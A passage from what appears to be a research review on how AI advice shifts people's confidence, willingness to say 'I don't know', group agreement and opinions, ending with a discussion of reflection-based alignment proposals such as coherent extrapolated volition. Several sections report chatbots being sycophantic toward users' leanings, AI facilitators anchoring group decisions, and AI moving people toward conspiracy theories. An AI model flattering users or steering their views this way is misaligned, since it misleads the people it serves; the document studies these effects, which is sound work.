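The more accurate answers may still be worth the worse calibration. In the first experiment, people started out 66% right and 70% confident. If everyone had the same confidence, the earlier formula gives a Brier score of about 0.23, which improves to between 0.20 and 0.22 after they see the AI's answer, with or without its confidence. By contrast, the single adviser in the COVID-19 experiment worsened the score by raising people's confidence without improving their answers.

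Sun and colleagues point out that overconfidence is harmless when a person only has to give an answer, as in a quiz, but harmful when she has to decide how much money or effort to stake on being right. An investor who is correct slightly more often but bets twice as much each time can end up poorer. The models in this experiment are now old, and more confidence would be justified if newer ones are right more often.

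People who used AI in the law-school experiment by Fernandes and colleagues overestimated their test scores, but AI users don't always do so. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Those who had never had AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and those who had used it without any special feedback underestimated theirs by 0.53, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

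### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Sometimes it is best not to answer a hard question. A doctor who admits she is unsure, for example, can order a test. Most experiments force people to choose an answer, so they can't detect whether an aid makes people answer when they shouldn't.

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five film experiments with 3,132 participants in total, and let people decline to answer in all of them. The AI advice was almost always wrong. Where money was at stake, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined.

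| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with money at stake | AI, with money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2. Recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3. Same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 4. Same, with reminders of the money and no ratings | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 5. AI answers shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

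With AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Without money at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments that measured it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, AI nearly doubled people's confidence, from 37.7 to 73.5 out of 100, even with money at stake.

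In the fourth experiment, per 100 questions, people without AI got 27 right and 32 wrong and declined to answer 41, so they lost about 50 cents. People with AI got 16 right and 76 wrong and declined to answer 8, so they lost about six dollars.

People with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. This is unusual, because people normally give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that a fluent answer makes people feel they know enough to respond.

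It's unclear how far this result applies to more accurate advice. With an AI that is usually right, people should decline to answer less often and be more confident. The newer models the researchers checked often answered these questions correctly, although they all failed on the hardest one. No one has tested whether people can still say "I don't know" at the right moments when the AI is only occasionally wrong.

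### Showing how sure the AI is

One possible remedy is to tell people how likely the AI is to be right. This worked badly in the experiment by Sun and colleagues because the models were overconfident. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI that gave a confidence score with each recommendation. Well-calibrated scores improved accuracy by 20%, and badly calibrated ones by only 2%. People tended to accept wrong recommendations that had high scores, and badly calibrated low scores led them to reject some correct ones.

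The summary of these results does not cover people's own confidence, but the effect on their answers is large. A developer who wants to display confidence scores should therefore first test whether the scores are well calibrated on the kind of question people will ask.

People can partly correct for bad confidence scores if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right about which colour had more dots in a short animation. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could only go by the AI's stated confidence. After each judgment, they learned whether they had been correct. The AI was right half the time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of confidence score.

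| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to allow for an AI that was consistently too confident or not confident enough. Reversed confidence was much harder to allow for, and 44% of the people who faced it never really learned to.

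Li and Steyvers describe the learning with this equation:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence, and *v* is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. *b* is her general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly she responds to its stated confidence. After each trial, she adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the gap between *v* and what happened.

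With the overconfident AI, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, while *w* rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. When the AI reported 60% confidence, a typical person would have given it about a 70% chance of being right at first and about 32% by the end. The AI was almost always wrong when it was that unsure, so 32% was still too high.

Conditions in this experiment were more helpful than real life in two ways. The scores were so informative that a perfect judge could have been right 97% of the time, and feedback came immediately. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical or career advice may not find out for years whether the advice was right, if ever.

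### Warnings and self-knowledge

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested such a warning on 400 people, who answered two hard law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad. One group saw ordinary advice, a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, a third saw uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth got an argument that did not state the answer.

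The table shows the results for the law-school questions when the person and the AI had disagreed at first.

| Version | Switched to right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

All three changes made people reject more bad advice, but only the reminder did so without making them reject more good advice. The reminder's overall benefit was barely statistically significant. It did not significantly improve final accuracy, and in the bean jar task it did not make people better at choosing which advice to follow. People may also learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer.

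On the law-school questions, people across all four versions gained more confidence when they followed incorrect advice or rejected correct advice than when they chose correctly. The reminder helped here too, since among people who saw it and followed the AI, confidence rose less when the advice was incorrect than when it was correct.

People who know their own limits seem to benefit more from AI. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), 732 people judged how likely it was that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Some got estimates from a well-calibrated AI for half of the photographs. Among equally able people, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the AI. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, presumably because they knew when to defer.

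Caplin and colleagues estimate that if everyone were well calibrated, AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much as it does now. They could not randomly assign calibration, so other traits of well-calibrated people may explain part of the benefit. But if the estimate is right, an aid that makes people overconfident could also make the next aid less useful to them.

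### How a tester can recognise the failure

People should become more confident when their answers improve, so a rise in confidence is not a problem by itself. A tester should compare the change in confidence with the change in accuracy, using a group without the aid as a baseline. If accuracy rises by six points and confidence by ten, the aid has added four points of overconfidence to people who were already well calibrated or overconfident. If people were underconfident to begin with, their confidence may now match their accuracy.

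The clearest warning sign is that people who start out wrong become surer without becoming more accurate. Another is that confidence rises as much when the AI is wrong as when it is right, which probably means people are responding to getting an answer from the AI, regardless of its quality. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, answers that the models were only 80% to 90% sure of made people more overconfident and no more accurate.

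Letting people answer "I don't know" can expose a failure that forced answers would hide. An aid that reduces these responses from 40% to 5% has helped if most of the extra answers are right. If the number of right answers stays the same or falls, the aid has only encouraged people to guess.

Testers can check a chatbot for sycophancy before recruiting any participants. Conlon and Schwardmann wrote two opening messages for each of their 30 decisions, one leaning each way, and counted the considerations in the replies. Their ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration when it supported the user's leaning. The same chatbot improved people's accuracy, so a bad result on this test is a reason to run an experiment with people but doesn't prove that the aid does harm.

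Users' reports are a poor way to find the problem. In the debugging experiment, the students rated the agreeable chatbot about as helpful and reliable as the corrective one, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that it was more agreeable. One student thought they had done worse with it because they had asked uninformed questions.

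## Groups: agreement, sameness and hardened views

Most of the experiments so far studied people individually. In practice, many people ask the same few AI systems the same questions, and an aid that improves each person's judgment can still leave a group worse off.

When opinions in a group move closer together, the reason matters. Members of a club may agree on a meeting room because one knew the price, another knew the size, and they shared both facts. They may also agree because they all asked the same chatbot. Researchers call this homogenization, and it can happen whether or not the chatbot was right. Views can also polarize. Two opposing camps may move further apart, or a group whose members already lean the same way may lean further after a discussion.

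### How a group can lose when its members gain

Suppose five people estimate a number whose true value is 100. The table shows their initial estimates and their later estimates in three scenarios.

| | The five estimates | Average error per person | Gap between highest and lowest | Error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70, 85, 95, 115, 130 | 19 | 60 | 1 |
| They pool their evidence | 97, 98, 100, 101, 104 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
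| They all ask an AI that says 111 | 108, 110, 111, 112, 114 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| They polarize | 60, 75, 85, 130, 150 | 32 | 90 | 0 |

The AI cuts the average person's error from 19 to 11, which would count as a success in an experiment that scored people individually. But the average of the five estimates goes from almost perfect to 11 too high. At the start, the low and high guesses cancelled out. Now everyone shares the AI's mistake, so averaging can't remove it.

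The general rule is an identity:

(error of the group's average)² = average squared error per person − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. In the example, the right-hand side is 455 − 454 = 1 at the start and 125 − 4 = 121 after people ask the AI. Individual errors shrink a lot, but the variance shrinks even more.

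This loss matters when somebody combines the judgments, for example by averaging forecasts or counting votes. It does no harm if the AI is right, and an AI that is much more accurate than the group's average will still help. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates doesn't reliably show whether people pooled good evidence or copied a wrong answer, because it is about the same in both cases. On political questions, varying which side the AI favours, as described earlier, can show whether a group is just following it.

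### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to bring groups together with AI comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. It works like this:

1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
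2. A language model drafts 16 statements meant to win the support of the whole group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner, using a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The members rank these statements and privately criticise the top one. The system then drafts and selects revised statements that take the criticisms into account.

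The research involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as a human mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. The mediators were promised a bonus if their group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and the experiment left out the criticism stage.

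People also rated their own positions before and after. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side and the share on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the rise equals one extra person joining the majority in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

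Participants reported no change in their opinion in 60.3% of rounds and moving closer to the group's opinion in 30.1%. They rated their views from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the article reports no separate measure of confidence, so it is unclear whether those who moved also became more or less sure.

#### Shared reasons or a shared text?

People may have agreed more because they learned each other's reasons. In a test of this explanation, 372 other people read and rated the opinions their group members had written, but had no mediator and no single text written to win everyone's support. Their agreement did not change, so reading each other's reasons in full is apparently not enough.

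However, they also skipped the criticism stage, so they may have thought less about each question. A good summary may also get a reason across better than several separate paragraphs. The effect doesn't seem to depend on AI, since opinions also converged, in an exploratory analysis, when the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gives a stronger reason to worry about homogenization. All of its groups used the machine to discuss the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for having fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, support for easier entry for asylum seekers from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%. The shifts on the minimum wage and net zero were smaller, and views on Brexit did not change.

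Separate groups might reach the same view because the arguments for it are better, or because the same language model influenced all of them. Tessler and colleagues measured how often the machine's statements leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion, but this did not significantly predict which way the group moved. The shift on national pride also makes a simple left-wing bias less likely. But their test could easily miss a statement that looks balanced but gives only one side its best arguments. No groups in the assembly discussed the questions without the machine, so the cause of the shifts remains uncertain.

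#### Criticisms and replies

Members of these groups never talk to each other, which concerns some critics. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues grant that their method loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships, but they point out that it is fast and cheap and gives every member equal weight.

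Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* that treating technology as the fix for problems with citizens' assemblies makes them less political and distracts from criticism of the assemblies themselves.

A deeper objection is to the goal of agreement itself. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues that some values conflict, and that democracy's merit is that the losing side keeps its standing and can try again. An AI system has to optimise for something, and the Habermas Machine optimises for consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair summary without sharing every view in it. They also found that the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, slightly more than minorities' average share of the group (29%). This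 is a good defence of the statements, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because people's own positions converged too.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine does not check facts, so a badly informed group may end up with a badly informed statement. This is the most important limitation for debiasing, because it means a group can come to agree without getting any closer to the truth.

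### AI facilitators in live discussions

Tessler and colleagues compared their machine with reading other people's opinions, not with an ordinary conversation. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a pair of Google DeepMind studies with 879 people, compared LLM facilitation with ordinary conversation. Groups of three spent five minutes discussing by text how to divide money between three charities. Each member privately proposed a split before and after the discussion. The decisions affected a real donation of $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence over it.

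The first study compared three AI models as facilitators. In the second, which had 675 participants, every group tried working without a facilitator and with each of two styles of AI facilitator. One AI facilitator summarised the discussion. The other followed a list of principles and stepped in when, for example, somebody was silent or the group agreed without giving reasons. The table shows agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

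| | Before discussion | After discussion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 51.8 | 80.7 | +28.9 |
| Summarising facilitator | 50.4 | 82.2 | +31.8 |
| Principles-based facilitator | 51.1 | 77.5 | +26.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because at least half of the conversations without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement. Group members also had a reason to settle on a number whatever they privately thought, so these scores are weaker evidence of people's beliefs than the position ratings in the Habermas Machine experiments.

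The facilitators did affect where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women got 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues suspect this happened because the facilitators kept repeating splits members had proposed, which made unusual proposals more prominent. Repeated numbers could act as anchors, like the arbitrary numbers in the anchoring experiments.

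A conversation from the first study shows how this can happen. One member wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to a charity for orphans. Another had chosen 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but said they could "definitely change". The AI repeated both splits. The first member then offered to go along with 50-50, the AI presented it as the group's decision, and everyone accepted it within about half a minute. The group might have chosen that split anyway, but the AI made an extreme and tentative proposal look like a consensus.

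An experiment that measured only agreement would have missed this influence. Members didn't seem to mind it, since they preferred having a facilitator and often said it made sure everyone was heard. Yet messages were spread about as unevenly among members as before, and people wrote slightly fewer of them.

### One assistant and many users

People who use the same assistant can also end up thinking alike without ever meeting. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text for or against social media. The direction of the suggestions influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, so people had not simply accepted the suggestions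 to save effort.

This shows that one biased assistant can push many people in the same direction, but not that it makes their opinions more alike. If everyone moves five points the same way, they are as far apart as before. To show homogenization, researchers have to compare the spread of opinions with and without the aid, and few have done so. *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners* (Just, 2025) is a registered trial that would do something close to this. People evaluate an idea before and after talking to a supportive, critical or balanced chatbot, and the planned outcomes include their confidence and how far their evaluations converge.

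The clearest evidence that AI reduces variety comes from creative writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that access to AI-generated ideas made short stories better on average but more similar to each other. The same trade-off could well apply to arguments, but stories have no right answer, so the result doesn't show whether people would start to make the same mistakes.

### A chatbot that argues for the middle

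Some researchers want opinions to converge because they consider political polarization harmful. In *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, Walter (2026) tested a chatbot designed to move people towards moderate positions. In the first experiment, 814 Americans said on a seven-step scale how much their country should support Ukraine, from stopping all support to doing whatever it takes. Walter excluded everyone who chose the middle option, keeping support at its current level. The rest talked for six minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed either to argue for that option or to confirm their existing view.

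| Change in position | Confirming chatbot | Depolarizing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the middle | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| None | 83.7% | 62.1% |
| Away from the middle | 6.7% | 4.6% |

(The remaining 0.5% in each group moved to the matching position on the other side.)

The average distance from the middle was about the same in both groups before the conversation. Afterwards it was 1.60 steps in the group that talked to the depolarizing chatbot, 20% less than the 2.00 steps in the other group. People who had talked to the depolarizing chatbot were also slightly less certain of their answer and said they could better understand people who disagreed with them, but they did not feel warmer towards those people.

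Many of those who moved picked the exact option the chatbot had recommended, perhaps partly to be polite. Walter addressed this with a second survey about a month later, with a different name and design so that it looked unrelated. About 70% of people answered it. Those who had talked to the depolarizing chatbot were still significantly closer to the middle, so politeness can't be the whole explanation. However, the difference had shrunk from 0.4 steps to roughly 0.2, because the comparison group had also drifted towards the middle.

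A second experiment compared the chatbot with people and with plain text, on whether the US should admit fewer immigrants. The human persuaders had the same list of arguments as the chatbot and could earn a dollar by changing their partner's opinion. A third group only read the list. The average distance from the middle of the scale fell by 0.14 steps with the chatbot, 0.10 with a human and 0.24 with the text. These differences were not significant, although one of Walter's additional analyses slightly favours the text. The experiment had no control group without persuasion, so some of the movement may have come from answering the same question twice.

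People enjoyed the chatbot more than the other two and felt it responded better to their concerns, but it was no more persuasive. The conspiracy experiments had suggested that a chatbot's strength is answering each person's own reasons. That may matter less for a policy question, where a short list can cover most of what people worry about.

The human persuaders also moved 0.12 steps closer to the middle, about as much as the people they were trying to persuade, but they felt they understood their opponents less than before.

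A depolarizing chatbot deliberately makes people's opinions more alike by steering everyone towards one answer that its designer chose. If that answer is wrong, the chatbot moves some people away from the truth. Walter points out that someone could use the same technique to weaken support for Ukraine, because some of the people who moved to the middle had started out fully in favour.

### Do aids harden a group's views?

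None of these experiments clearly shows an ordinary AI aid strengthening the views that a whole group already held. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues) comes closest. It starts from the finding that discussion among like-minded people tends to make their views more extreme, and attributes this to people hearing mostly arguments for the side they already favour and adjusting their views to fit in.

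An AI that only looks for common ground inside such a group could make both problems worse. Xia and colleagues compared this kind of AI with one that brought in missing points of view, drawn from a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people. Groups of four discussed climate policies with each AI in turn. More people moved in the direction their group already leaned with the common-ground AI than with the other.

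This is weak evidence, because only 16 students took part and no group talked without AI. The AI that looked for common ground may have hardened views, or it may only have failed to stop them from hardening. Missing viewpoints mostly kept people where they were, and did not make them more likely to move against their group's leaning.

Other results suggest that an agreeable chatbot is not enough to make people's positions more extreme. Walter's comparison chatbot was explicitly instructed to strengthen people's confidence in their view, yet their average distance from the middle barely changed. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, however, chatbots instructed to be sycophantic made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. The difference may come from the topics or from how the chatbots behaved, but nobody has tested the two approaches side by side.

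Asking people to defend their position doesn't necessarily harden it either. In the first experiment of *Beyond argumentation*, a Socratic chatbot prompted people to state arguments for their position. Extreme positions on a gun regulation ended up more moderate than after reflective writing without such a dialogue. Writing alone may be riskier, since people who did this in the experiment by Li and colleagues became slightly more extreme. Persuasive messages are a separate danger, as AI-written ones reinforced people's existing beliefs in studies by Willer that Stanford GSB describes.

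An aid that hardened everyone's views could easily go unnoticed in a politically mixed sample. If supporters of a policy moved up five points and opponents moved down five, the average opinion would stay the same. Researchers can detect this by measuring how far each person moves in the direction they already leaned, and comparing that shift with the shift among people who discussed the question without AI.

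## What the results mean for alignment proposals based on reflection

A chatbot that steers people towards moderate opinions or away from conspiracy theories pursues an aim that its designers chose. Some AI researchers and philosophers would rather not make that choice for everyone. They propose that a powerful AI should pursue whatever people would value after thinking for much longer, and much better, than they do now. This approach is usually called indirect normativity. According to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, it specifies an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them.

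These proposals all depend on reflection improving what people value. No experiment has had people reflect under ideal conditions, but the experiments can show whether ordinary reflection at least moves their values in the right direction.

### The proposals

The best-known alignment proposal based on reflection is coherent extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky, 2004). Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him.

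Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity and to moral as well as factual questions. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agree.

He expects this to go wrong in three ways. The result may be unpredictable, which he calls spread. It may contradict itself, which he calls muddle. Or it may be so far from a person's current views that nobody could explain it to her, which he calls distance. Where the spread is large, the AI should leave options open. It should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. If our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying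 it. (Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building these rules on agreement into the AI's starting design, and the essay includes both views.)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this approach in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arguing that an AI far wiser than us would be more likely to have true beliefs, including about what is worth doing, so we should leave such questions to it where we can. Such deference is sensible only if the AI really is wiser and shares the aim of answering the questions well.

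Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* writes the idea as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world *w* a score:

U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection

The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected score. The formula is precise about everything except the "idealized process of reflection", which Christiano (2012) tries to define in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Roughly, he describes a simulated person who has an enormous amount of time and computing power, can build a society of helpers, and finally writes down a utility function for the AI. He claims this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that isn't obviously terrible, but he doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

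Other proposals leave the reflecting to real people. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needs to work out what future it wants, before doing anything irreversible. He calls this period the long reflection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill treats it as an ideal that societies can try to approximate.

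More recently, some researchers have proposed using AI to improve human reasoning before people make the biggest decisions. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue for speeding up the development of AI applications that help people foresee dangers, judge them well and coordinate. These tools would build directly on the aids used in the experiments.

The proposals need different things from reflection:

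| Proposal | Must it correct mistakes? | Must different starting points and orders lead to similar results? | Must the result be stable? | Must it be independent of who helps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yes | Yes, or the AI leaves the question open | Yes | Mostly, though the programmers choose the starting design |
| Christiano's formalization | Yes | Only enough that any likely result is acceptable | Yes, before the AI acts on it | Yes, including the design of the simulation |
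| Long reflection | Yes | Enough for people to agree on what to do | Yes, before anything irreversible | Yes |
| AI tools for big decisions | Yes | No | Until the decision | Yes |

### Correcting mistakes

Fred's mistake is about a fact. People often correct such mistakes when an aid gives them the evidence they lack, as many conspiracy believers did. Simply encouraging people to think has worked less well. BIT's general questions did not significantly reduce any of its four biases. So the experiments support "if we knew more" more than "if we thought for longer".

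Yudkowsky also wants reflection to find moral mistakes. He suspects that something we now consider normal will horrify later generations as slavery horrifies us, and he wants the AI to discover it early. No experiment can test whether reflection does this, so researchers can only test for something weaker, such as whether reflection stops people's moral judgments from depending on irrelevant details like the order of two questions.

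### Philosophers who saw the cases in a different order

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) ran the largest such test, reported in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Every participant judged two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar. In the other, someone stops it by pushing a man into its path or dropping him there through a trapdoor. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), and the researchers randomised the order of the cases.

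A random half of the participants were also asked to reflect by considering arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they would respond if the case were different or described differently. They had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but most took much longer. The median time for the first case was 98 seconds, twice as long as without the instructions.

The order made a large difference. On average, people rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 if they saw that case first and 4.2 if they saw it second. The midpoint is 4, so the average verdict moved from slightly good to slightly bad. Order also affected how many people gave both cases the same rating:

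| Who rated which cases | Same rating, switch case first | Same rating, switch case second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, switching and pushing | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, switching and dropping | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

Instructions to reflect changed people's judgments. With them, 39% of people rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% without them. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that the instructions reduced the effect of order. The experiment would probably have detected a halving of that effect, but it could have missed a smaller reduction.

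Expertise didn't reduce the effect either. The effect looks larger among the ethics professors than among the other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem were affected about as much as the rest.

The researchers also tested whether wording affected people's choices. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and a riskier one has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Among philosophers who saw this type of problem first, 32% chose the risky programme when the text said how many people would "be saved", and 79% chose it when the text described the same outcomes in terms of deaths. Instructions to reflect didn't significantly reduce this gap, even though the researchers told people to think about other ways of describing the case.

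The wording effect might not be an error if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", because the two descriptions would then differ in meaning. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the wording should then have mattered just as much in the second scenario people saw, and it mattered less. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)*, later studies have confirmed that order affects moral philosophers' judgments.

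These results are a reason to worry about coherent extrapolated volition, but they don't show that people would end up with different values. An order effect in a single session might fade within a day. If it does, it adds noise to people's judgments, and an AI could reduce that noise by simulating the judgments under many orders and averaging them. The danger is greater if an early judgment shapes the principles a person adopts, because those principles will affect many later judgments.

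The evidence on principles is mixed. In an earlier experiment, the order of the cases changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. The 2015 experiment did not replicate that result (59% accepted the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other). In the same experiment, though, reading about a push rather than a trapdoor affected philosophers' views on whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them impersonally. Nobody checked whether these differences lasted.

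People also start with different personalities. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that personality was related to judgments about free will even among people with verifiable expertise on the subject. Years of study had apparently not brought them to the same view. However, this correlation can't show what the same people would think after many more years, or with better help.

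### Four ways to make people think harder

Schwitzgebel and Cushman used one set of instructions. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tried four ways of encouraging reflection in five experiments with about 1,800 ordinary people. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering. Some expected double pay for the right answer, some knew they would have to explain their reasons, and some solved a maths puzzle first to put them in an analytical frame of mind.

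The cases came from the philosophy of knowledge and language, not ethics. In one, Wanda looks at a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the correct time. Most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is, while many other people say she does. The researchers chose cases like this because philosophers largely agree on the answer, which gave the researchers a standard to compare people's answers with.

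Reflection barely changed people's answers. Kneer and colleagues made 18 comparisons with people who answered in the ordinary way and report a difference in only two, both in the clock case. In both, reflection moved people further from the philosophers' answer. One difference isn't significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.15). The other, the effect of extra pay, is significant (*p* = 0.004), but across 18 comparisons at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. In the first, smaller experiment on the same case, extra pay had seemed to move people towards the philosophers' answer.

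People who chose to spend longer on their answers didn't answer differently from others, and neither did people who said they enjoyed analytical thinking. The experiments could have missed a small effect of this kind of reflection, but a large one is unlikely.

Kneer and colleagues distinguish thin reflection, which is just attention and effort, from thicker kinds. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, for example, thinks philosophers' questions call for a dialogue in which somebody varies the examples, draws out implications and offers other interpretations. He doubted experimenters could study this without giving up their usual methods. A chatbot can now hold such a dialogue with a thousand people, and Li and colleagues came close to doing so before their policy discussions. About twice as many people changed position after talking to their AI as after writing about the same questions alone.

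Thicker reflection therefore seems more likely to change people's minds. But it also gives the helper more influence, because the helper has to choose which examples to vary and which implications to draw out.

If careful lay people don't arrive at the philosophers' answer about Wanda, they may need a better kind of reflection, or philosophers may agree partly because they had the same teachers and read the same books. If the second explanation is right, agreement among thoughtful people is weaker evidence that reflection converges.

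### Results that last, and results that depend on the helper

Some of the changes in earlier experiments lasted for months. The conspiracy conversations still had an effect after two months, and the critical-thinking class still had one after sixteen months. The effect of Walter's depolarizing chatbot had roughly halved after one month.

The proposals need a stronger kind of stability, in which further thinking and new arguments would not change the result. No experiment has brought people to that point. Even a person's own sense of having settled a question is a poor guide to whether they have reached it, since the order of presentation affected philosophers who reported stable opinions.

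Much more evidence exists on whether people's conclusions depend on the AI that helps them, and most of it is unfavourable to these proposals. AI systems moved undecided people towards conspiracy theories about as easily as away from them. Groups that agree after using the same assistant may have found the better answer or been influenced in the same way.

Sincere attempts to make people reflect can have opposite effects. BIT's questions seemed to make people's verdicts on diverting the train and pushing the man more similar, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions made people less likely to rate such cases the same. The studies had different participants and measures, so they don't directly compare the two methods. But if an AI used both methods to find out what people think about the trolley problem "on reflection", it might get different answers, and neither study shows which to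 trust.

Yudkowsky accepts some of this dependence. He writes that different reasonable starting designs may lead to different self-approving final designs, and that even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could affect the outcome. He doesn't mind, provided that all of these outcomes are good places to live. That is much weaker than requiring a single right answer, but no experiment with today's aids can show whether it would be met.

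### Might there be no single outcome?

*On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), gives the most thorough argument that reflection may have no single outcome. It examines the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of her would value it. On this view, the idealized version's attitudes make the thing valuable, rather than reflecting a truth that was already there. What is valuable for the person therefore depends on the procedure that produces her idealized version.

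People have conflicting desires, intuitions and habits, and the procedure has to turn them into something coherent. If a person instead had a clear list of goals in her brain, the procedure could give her more information and leave the list alone. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure.

#### Give the person all the facts

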